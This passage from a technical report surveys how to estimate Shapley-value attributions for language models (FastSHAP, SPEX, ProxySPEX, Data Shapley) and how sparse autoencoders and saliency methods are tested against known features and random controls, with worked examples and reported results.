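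Suppose a proxy for "not very good" captures everything except the interaction of +2 between "very" and "good". Its Shapley values are −6 for "not", 0 for "very" and +1 for "good". The missing interaction adds 0, +1 and +1, which restores the original values of −6, +1 and +2. Because "not" isn't part of that interaction, its estimate no longer has any sampling error, although its original contributions ranged from −11 to −1. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) allows any learned proxy whose Shapley values can be computed. It proves a bound for this method in which the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of parts and the error depends on how well the proxy fits. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), a similar proxy improved accuracy when fitting it didn't use too much of the total budget.

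### Training a network to predict the values

KernelSHAP repeats its computation for every input. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network, called an explainer, to output all of an input's Shapley values in one pass. Each training step draws an input and some subsets of its parts, and penalizes the explainer when its values fail to predict the model's outputs with everything outside each subset masked. This is KernelSHAP's objective averaged over many inputs, so training doesn't require any true Shapley values.

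A final step spreads any gap in the total equally over the parts. If the explainer predicted −5, +1 and +3 for the three words, the sum would be −1 instead of −3, so the step would subtract 2/3 from each value. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the estimates' overall distance from the true values.

On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 inputs, sampling methods needed between 200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. As with a dictionary, training FastSHAP's explainer is worthwhile only if it saves more compute than the training uses. An explainer trained on 100,000 prompts with 32 masks each would need 3.2 million masked passes, as many as about 195 sampled explanations at 16,384 passes each. The explainer also has a narrower use than a dictionary, because it works for only one model, one choice of output and one way of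 masking.

FastSHAP also assumes inputs of a fixed length. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues built Seq2SHAP, a version that handles varying lengths, for models that take images and text. Each masked pass through such a model takes a lot of compute, so they run the masked inputs once, store the results, and train the explainer on KernelSHAP estimates computed from them.

On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per input, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 masks. Its results had a correlation of about 0.99 with KernelSHAP's, but on a single score that combines the average values of the text and image tokens, so errors on individual tokens can cancel. KernelSHAP with only 200 masks did slightly better on the same test, so doing well on this test may not require very accurate values.

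### Using fewer, larger parts

The simplest way to reduce computation is to give credit to sentences or sections instead of tokens. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also group neighbouring image patches, although their stated aim is to keep images and text balanced.

Attribution can also be done in stages. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that score paragraphs first and then divide them into sentences or words. For the example 4,096-token prompt, scoring 64 passages takes 3,072 passes, and scoring the 256 tokens in the four most important passages takes another 16,384. The total is about a twentieth of the 393,216 passes needed to score every token at once. However, this approach can miss a word in a low-scoring passage that matters only in combination with a word elsewhere.

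Grouping can also change how much credit a piece of text gets. If an output of 1 requires three facts together, each fact gets a third of the credit. Merging two of them into one sentence leaves two players, which get half each, so the merged sentence gets half the credit, while its two facts got two thirds when counted separately.

Naudot and colleagues test a sliding window that keeps the individual parts but varies only a few neighbouring ones at a time, leaving everything outside the window in the prompt. With a fixed window size, the number of passes grows linearly with input length.

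For "not very good" and a window of two words, this method gives −11 for "not", +1.5 for "very" and −3 for "good". The values sum to −12.5 instead of −3, and "good" has the wrong sign. The method never measures what "good" adds when "not" is absent, because the two words never share a window.

### SPEX and interactions between input parts

The methods so far give each input part one number, so they can't show which parts work together. Listing every combination is impractical, since 100 parts have about 79 million combinations of up to five, so SPEX searches for the few that matter.

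It starts from the fact that the model's output $f$, as a function of the subset $S$ of parts present, has a *Fourier expansion*:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

Every combination of parts $T$ has a coefficient $F(T)$. The sum adds the coefficient when an even number of the parts in $T$ are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. The eight outputs for "not very good" give these coefficients:

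| Combination | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| not | 3 |
| very | −0.5 |
| good | −1 |
| not, good | −2.5 |
| very, good | 0.5 |
| not, very | 0 |
| not, very, good | 0 |

The expansion contains the same information as the eight outputs, and the Shapley values can be computed from it with a short formula. In this example, each word's Shapley value is −2 times the coefficient of the term for that word alone.

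The expansion is useful because the squared coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of the output over random masks. Here the single words account for 61% of the variance, and adding the combination of "not" and "good" raises this to 98.5%. If most coefficients are close to zero, a property called *sparsity*, the few large ones can predict the output well.

SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

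1. It runs the model on 256 masks chosen so that a small Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, each combining many coefficients. Because large coefficients are rare, many of the sums contain only one.
2. It repeats the masks with certain parts switched from present to absent or the reverse. Each switch changes the signs of some coefficients and not others, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the combination. Switching one part at a time would take $n$ repeats. SPEX takes its switches from an error-correcting code, which needs only about $5\log_2 n$ and tolerates some noise.
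3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which can leave a single large one in other sums, and continues until it finds no more. Three different random groupings make it less likely that two large coefficients always end up together.

For inputs of 93 to 215 parts, this took 31,488 masked passes in the main experiments. Butler and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000 for 100 parts. Using fewer sums reduces the number of passes but also lowers accuracy.

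Kang and colleagues measured *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation predicts the model's output for new random masks. A score of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the average output scores 0. The table gives results for DistilBERT, a small language model, judging whether film reviews are positive. LIME fits a linear model with few nonzero terms.

| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
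|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

SPEX therefore works with about 1,000 input parts, though less faithfully than on short inputs. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions about passages of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX scored 0.55 for faithfulness, compared with 0.46 for LIME.

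### How SHAP can score below zero

A negative score means that the explanation predicts masked outputs worse than a constant would. Even exact Shapley values can score below zero. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when three facts are all present, and 0 otherwise, each fact gets a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding these values predicts 1/3 when one fact is present and 2/3 when two are, but the model outputs 0 in both cases, so the faithfulness is −0.9. If the model required ten facts, it would be about −280.

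Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values only have to add up to the right total for the full input. LIME also assigns one number to each word, yet its scores stayed near 0.6 on long reviews, so ignoring interactions can't be the whole explanation. The test uses random masks, almost all of which remove about half the words in a long review, whereas KernelSHAP gives extra weight to masks that remove very few words or nearly all of them.

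Sampling error may add to the problem. If each of 1,500 values had an independent error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation, those errors alone would lower the score by about 3.75. The experiment doesn't distinguish between Shapley values that were estimated poorly and accurate values that predict poorly.

### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

ProxySPEX reduces the number of passes by assuming that interactions are also *hierarchical*, meaning that if a combination matters, some of the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. "Not" and "good" fit this pattern because each word also has its own coefficient.

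To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues took the combinations with the largest coefficients SPEX had found and removed one part from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations also had coefficients among the largest. They ran the test on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, using DistilBERT and the image-text model CLIP, so it is less certain that large generative models behave the same way.

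The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks and record the outputs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they can split on "not" first and then on "good" within each branch.
3. Extract the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. At each split, the average of the two branches gives the coefficients without that part, and half their difference gives the coefficients with it.
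4. Keep the largest coefficients, about 200 in the tests, and refit their sizes to the recorded outputs if that improves the predictions.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a small tree splits on "not" and then on "good", and ignores "very". Without "not", the outputs are 0 and 6, which average 3. With "not", they are −1 and −5, which average −3. Half the difference between these averages is 3, the coefficient for "not" in the earlier table.

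ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the masked passes, or roughly 2,000 for 100 parts. It ran only about three times faster on DistilBERT and five times faster on CLIP. With the same number of masks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO, a linear regression that sets small effects to zero. Butler and colleagues compared it with the LASSO because SHAP had scored below zero in the earlier work.

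The largest model tested had at most 8 billion parameters. The main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, but the appendix lists a 3-billion-parameter one. ProxySPEX also did poorly on artificial functions whose interactions weren't hierarchical. If two parts matter only together, splitting on either one first doesn't improve the trees' fit.

### When the model's responses are random

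Random responses break the efficiency property of Shapley values, and Naudot and colleagues restore it by storing one result per subset of input parts. For ten parts, this also reduces the number of model calls from 10,240 to 1,024.

However, one unusual stored response can affect every value. Suppose the model scores "not good" at +1 instead of −5, and the program stores that result. The Shapley values for "not", "very" and "good" become −5, −1 and +3. They still add up to −3, but "very" now has the wrong sign. The consistent total also hides the randomness from the user, as Naudot and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging several responses per subset would make the values more stable, but it takes more calls and doesn't restore efficiency unless the program stores the averages.

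The experiment was small. GPT-4.1 mini suggested a diagnosis from lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, and each response was scored by its similarity to the response to the full list. The reference was the version without storage, whose results were themselves noisy.

SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid random responses in their question-answering tests by keeping the original answer fixed and measuring the probability the model assigns to it when parts of the prompt are masked. This needs only one forward pass per mask, but it can't show what the model would have written instead.

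### The choice of mask

Even with a better estimator, researchers still have to choose how to remove a word. Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP was accurate under three removal conventions on one dataset, but each convention has its own correct values.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, replace missing phrases with neutral text they choose by hand. FinBERT, a language model for finance, gives a sentence about "strong earnings for this quarter" a sentiment score of 0.94, on a scale from −1 to 1. The reference version, with "financial statement for this year" instead, scores −0.04. Shapley attribution assigns 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to "strong".

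If the reference text had been negative, with a score of −0.9, there would have been 1.84 to share out for the same sentence and model. The attribution would then explain why the sentence is more positive than bad news, rather than why it is more positive than an ordinary report, as it does with neutral text.

SPEX and ProxySPEX replace words with a placeholder, which avoids choosing a reference by hand. But a prompt with half its words replaced looks unlike normal text, so the output may partly reflect how the model handles damaged input. By default, FastSHAP trains another model, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's output from the parts that remain. A single pass through the surrogate approximates the original model's average output over plausible replacements for the missing parts. However, a word can then get credit for information it carries about its neighbours, even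 if the original model ignores that word.

In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) add clarifications to ambiguous phrases, rather than removing anything, and measure how much the model's uncertainty falls. For example, in a question about a man in a suit who walks into "the bank", one clarification might specify a financial institution and another a riverbank. The Shapley values then show which phrases are most worth clarifying.

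### Crediting attention heads and training examples

The same mathematics works when the players are parts of the model. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1 8B's attention heads, which move information between tokens. In each of three experiments, they took the 96 heads in three layers, switched off random subsets and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions. Each experiment used 5,000 subsets and took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU.

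On the remaining 111 questions, keeping the heads selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected with the LASSO. Interactions between heads, especially within the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in later layers. These results are evidence about the model's internal parts, but they don't identify what any head represents.

Training examples can also be the players. The output is then the trained model's performance, and removing an example means training again without it. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, ProxySPEX used 300,000 existing training runs, each on a random half of the 50,000 images. It found near-duplicate images that supplied the same information, and images from different classes that helped only in combination. That many training runs would be too expensive for a large language model.

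*Data Shapley* gives each training example its Shapley value. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to add examples in random order, retrain the model as they are added, and stop once further examples make almost no difference. Even so, a single ordering may require thousands of training runs.

### Data Shapley in one training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing credit at each training step. A training step changes the model only slightly, so the effect on its loss for a chosen validation text is close to linear. Under that approximation, the reduction in loss from a batch is the sum of the reductions from its examples. There are no interactions to divide, and each example's Shapley value is just its own term:

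$$\eta_t\; g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $g_{\text{val}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients of the model's loss on the validation text and on the training example. The credit is positive when learning from the example also lowers the loss on the validation text. With a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients of $(1,2)$ for the validation text and $(2,1)$ for the example, the credit is 0.04. A second example with gradient $(1,-1)$ gets −0.01. Each example's total credit is the sum over all steps.

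Calculating a separate gradient for every example is normally slow. Wang and colleagues show how to get all the products during the ordinary backward pass, which adds almost nothing to training time if there is enough GPU memory. On GPT-2, the linear approximation was usually within 10% of the true change in loss at each step. A second-order version, which includes interactions between pairs of examples, was within 4% but needs two backward passes.

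In the GPT-2 study, about 16% of the text in the Pile, a widely used training dataset, had negative Shapley values even though its creators had already filtered it. Removing that text made training converge faster and improved the final model. General text received more credit early in training, while text close to the validation topic mattered more later. Training passages also received substantial credit when the validation text was a complete rewrite of them, so the method measures more than memorization.

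This saves a lot of compute, because the amount needed now grows with the length of a single training run instead of the number of possible datasets. But the resulting values measure an example's contribution to that particular run, while retraining measures its average contribution. Each step starts from the model trained on all the earlier data, so the values leave out how removing an early example would have changed later steps.

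*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) objects that the validation text has to be available before training starts. Someone who notices strange behaviour in a finished model can't trace it with this method unless they repeat the run or saved enough of it to recalculate the gradients. By contrast, researchers can train a feature dictionary without knowing which behaviour they will later need to explain.

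### Explaining a model through an API

Attribution by masking only requires changing the input and scoring the output, so it works on models whose developers sell API access but keep the weights private. Several of the faster methods do not work on these models.

| Method | Work for each explanation | Work in advance | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, SPEX, ProxySPEX | Hundreds to tens of thousands of masked passes | None | Outputs |
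| FastSHAP | One explainer pass | Masked passes and explainer training | Outputs |
| Seq2SHAP | Two model passes and one explainer pass | Masked passes and explainer training | Internal activations |
| Gradient attribution | About three forward passes' worth of compute | None | Weights |
| Feature dictionary | One model pass and one encoder pass | Collecting activations and dictionary training | Internal activations |

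API use can be cheap for short prompts. At $0.10 per million input tokens, 16,384 masked passes on a 256-token prompt cost about 42 cents. The 393,216 passes for a 4,096-token prompt cost about $160. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer cost more, because every masked pass may produce another chain of reasoning. Some scoring methods also need output-token probabilities, which not every API provides.

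Kang and colleagues investigated an error by GPT-4o mini through its API. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which made "True" the correct response to "You should not pull the lever." The model answered "False" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error most strongly to the two uses of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley".

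Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) checked the two explanations in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* by changing the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This supports the interaction SPEX found, at least for this prompt. It also fits the suggestion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but confirming that the model represents that version internally would require access to its activations.

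## Tests against known features and random controls

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and get readable labels without containing the features the model uses. An attribution can also add up to the right total and still mislead someone about what the model would do. Researchers check for these failures by testing a method on data where they already know the answer, or by applying it to a random control, such as a network with random weights, to see whether the scores fall.

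### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each artificial activation as a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of dictionary with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so every dictionary had the right width and sparsity. They measured recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 when a latent points the same way as a feature and 0 when the two are perpendicular.

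In the uniform setting, each feature was active in one of every 160 activations. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries (a nested design explained below) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the long-tailed setting, which is more like real text, the most common features were active once in 16 activations and the rarest once in about 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

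Explained variance did not reveal the problem because rare features contribute so little to it. In this setting, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest 57% account for 1.4%.

The test is also hard because 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions interfere so strongly that about 40 absent features would match an activation better than a typical present one. The same calculation for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 random directions and 160 active, gives about five absent features. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the uniform data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three designs failed because of how they were trained.

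Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also came first on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Both tests rest on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If real activations don't fit that assumption, TopK's advantage may not carry over to them.

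### Freezing parts of a dictionary

There is no list of true features for a real language model, so the team compared trained dictionaries with three handicapped ones:

- Frozen decoder: each latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns when to activate it.
- Frozen encoder: random weights decide which activations each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
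- Soft-frozen decoder: each latent's direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

The controls scored close to fully trained dictionaries on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing test uses the single latent that best predicts a concept, as Gao and colleagues did. The editing test changes latents and aims to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

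These figures come from the best control for each test, and no single control matched the trained dictionary on every test. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
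| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results mostly suggest that the metrics are weak rather than the dictionaries. Some of the controls also contain more structure than they appear to.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the editing result, can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for it to score well. Raising the minimum cosine with the random start to 0.95, which caps alignment with a true feature at about 0.3, lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so the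 metrics do tolerate very poor alignment.

The frozen decoder's random directions follow the overall spread of real activations, and its encoder is fully trained. Automated interpretation depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant control for that test. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, and guessing would score 0.5. Automated interpretation therefore did distinguish a trained dictionary from the control with a random encoder.

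The editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so a method that changed nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. These similar scores are little evidence that random directions edit as well as learned ones, because neither did much.

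Probing can mislead in a different way because it picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some will fit a concept by luck. It is also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests repeatedly on the same dictionary and found that scores from two single runs of one-latent probing must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained dictionary and the frozen decoder was 0.029, which is below that threshold. Averaging three runs makes smaller gaps detectable, and across all models and designs, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. They were better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance.

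Chanin also found that two of the six SAEBench tests could give a dictionary lower scores the longer it trained. Such a test can't show whether a dictionary is good or bad. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their findings as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The synthetic test is stronger evidence against the dictionaries themselves because it measured recovery directly.

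Some newer tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several dictionaries on the same layer of a vision model from different random starts. Li removed one latent's contribution, then separately removed the contribution of its closest match in another dictionary, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, but none did when the second dictionary had a frozen random decoder.

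That zero partly follows from the control's design, since a random direction rarely points the same way as a learned one. Still, Li's test measures a property that trained dictionaries have and this control lacks.

A simpler fix is to swap the labels. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, scored each unit on passages written to fit another unit's name. Neurons and random directions still scored 36–66% because they were active on almost any text, while dictionary latents scored 2–4%.

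### Dictionaries for models with random weights

Another control trains the dictionary as usual, but on a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. In some copies, the random weights matched the mean and variance of the original weights. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the highlighted-text test explained earlier.

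On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network still receives real text, which explains much of this. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but not the sparse code $z$. A dictionary can therefore find a latent for the token "cat" in an untrained network, and the label "the word cat" will be correct.

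In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, whereas most latents in the random models remained specific to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that a dictionary has found computation the model learned, but they don't conclude that dictionaries never find it.

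The replies seem to have been mixed. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed part of them to the labelling procedure. The account is second-hand, and changing the labelling procedure wouldn't remove the sparse structure that comes from the text.

### Feature absorption

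Even a latent with a good label can miss cases because of feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general latent for words that start with L. It sometimes stays inactive on "lion" because a specific latent for that token activates instead.

The sparsity objective encourages feature absorption. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1 on the token "lion". The dictionary can activate one latent for each direction at 1, for a total of 2. Alternatively, the "lion" latent can point midway between the two directions and activate at 1.41, while the "starts with L" latent stays at zero. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one latent instead of two and has a smaller L1 penalty. The "starts with L" latent then means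 "starts with L, except lion", so anyone using it to find words that start with L will miss "lion".

A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, such as "lemon" and "London", and each can create another exception. In the benchmark results that Paulo and Belrose discuss, absorption increases with both dictionary width and training length. More varied training data didn't steadily reduce it in the experiments on Llama-3.1 8B.

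Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann et al., 2025) change the objective instead. The latents form nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If the smallest group contains the L latent but not the "lion" latent, leaving the L latent inactive on "lion" gives a squared error of 2. Activating it at 1 reduces the error to 1, so training favors keeping it active.

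Bussmann and colleagues reported that Matryoshka dictionaries had less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the lowest feature recovery of the four designs, even though many of the benchmark's features form hierarchies. So reducing absorption doesn't mean that a dictionary has found the right features.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

If a layer had one correct list of features and training reliably found it, two training runs should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions.

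Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared only 42% of their latents. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, although the latent matched to it in the other dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. A single training run can evidently miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

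Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions, which is a more lenient test. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the latents were stable, meaning they appeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth were unstable, meaning they appeared in at most 5%.

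Unstable latents often responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Removing them harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

Some of the disagreement between runs may only reflect different ways of dividing the same region of activation space. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of 100 features in a single two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries tended to find the plane, but a latent in it reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs, because many different sets of directions can describe a plane. In GPT-2, too, unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same subspace.

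Stability also distinguishes trained models from models with random weights, which automated interpretation fails to do. When the team trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, but the latents' descriptions could still score highly.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, since two dictionaries could share the same absorption error. The most stable design is also not necessarily the most accurate. In one comparison at similar sparsity, ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty had 81% stable latents, against 52% for TopK, but they explained 83% of the variance and TopK explained 89%. TopK also recovered nearly every feature in the uniform synthetic test, so two runs there must have agreed almost completely. Runs on GPT-2 and Llama don't agree that closely, which suggests that real activations are messier than the synthetic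 data.

### Saliency maps and random networks

Researchers had earlier run similar tests on attribution methods. A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that an attribution method credits for an image model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps changed when they randomised the model's weights or trained it on random labels. Some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the training labels. The paper compared these methods to edge detectors, which need no model.

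According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. In one example, a network trained on random labels couldn't classify handwritten digits better than chance, but many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input copies the picture's shape into the attribution map, whatever the model does. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a bird's outline stayed visible in the map after the model's weights were randomised, whereas the plain gradient map changed greatly.

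Exact Shapley values can't be independent of the model in this way, because they have to add up to a change in its output. But an explanation that depends on the model may still not answer the user's question.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some common questions can't be answered reliably from certain attributions, even if the attributions are computed exactly. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness (also called efficiency) and are linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

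The theorem applies only to questions about how the output responds when one input changes within a fixed range around its current value and the others stay the same. Examples are whether raising an applicant's income would raise their chance of a loan, and whether the output depends on a watermark in an X-ray. According to the theorem, no rule based only on the attribution can be guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing. In the worst case, the rule's true-positive and true-negative rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

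For a model with one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the total change in output from the baseline, so models that respond differently to small changes in the input can get the same attribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs $x$, so its output rises from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both get an attribution of 1, but increasing the input slightly raises model A's output and lowers model B's. A third model whose output rises to 1 and returns to 0 gets an attribution of 0, even though its output is changing at $x = 1$. Linearity allows the same construction within a model with many inputs.

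The theorem requires that the input can take more than a few values, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question, and that the possible models include ones flexible enough to bend as model B does. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

It doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete and do give the right answer for a small enough change. It also doesn't imply that Shapley values are incorrect measures of the average contribution they define.

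Because of the first condition, the theorem doesn't directly apply to the word attributions in this report, where each word is either present or masked. The same kind of mistake can still happen. In "not very good", for example, "good" got a positive Shapley value but a negative leave-one-out score. Latents have continuous strengths, so when they are the players, the theorem can apply to questions about turning one slightly up or down.

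A worst-case proof doesn't show how often this goes wrong in practice. For one family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both the loan-type and the watermark-type question. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images.

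They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. One masked pass is enough to find out what happens when "good" is deleted.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which resembles the seed problem in dictionaries. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely more on the first and an equally good model more on the second. No single ranking of the two inputs is then faithful to both models, and the only solution is to leave the inputs unranked. The proof, which a computer has checked in the language Lean, limits claims about which inputs are important in general, but it does not prevent ranking the inputs of one fixed model.

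### Which failures more scale should repair

More width and data should help dictionaries find rare features, as the results on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest. But more width and data probably would not have helped the three designs that failed in the uniform synthetic test, because those dictionaries already had one latent per feature and every feature appeared once in 160 activations.

For seed dependence, more training helps up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell as training grew from 10 million tokens, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion. The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while Gerasimov and colleagues found different trends in different places:

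| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 32,768 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Overlap was lower on Llama 3 8B than on Pythia 160M, but the Llama dictionaries were also four times as wide, so the difference can't be attributed to model size alone. Several training runs may be a better use of extra compute than one wider dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different seeds, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had fewer unstable latents and nearly the same explained variance.

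Weak metrics may become less informative at larger scale. Automated interpretation separated trained from random weights fairly well in the smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A wider dictionary also gives a probing test more latents to choose from, so the best random one should score higher. For both problems, reporting the score of a control of the same width alongside the dictionary's own would help more than improving the dictionary.

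More masked passes reduce sampling error in attribution, but the theorem applies even when that error is zero. It also applies to larger models, since the proof requires only enough flexibility, and larger networks have more.

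## Comparisons with simpler methods on set tasks

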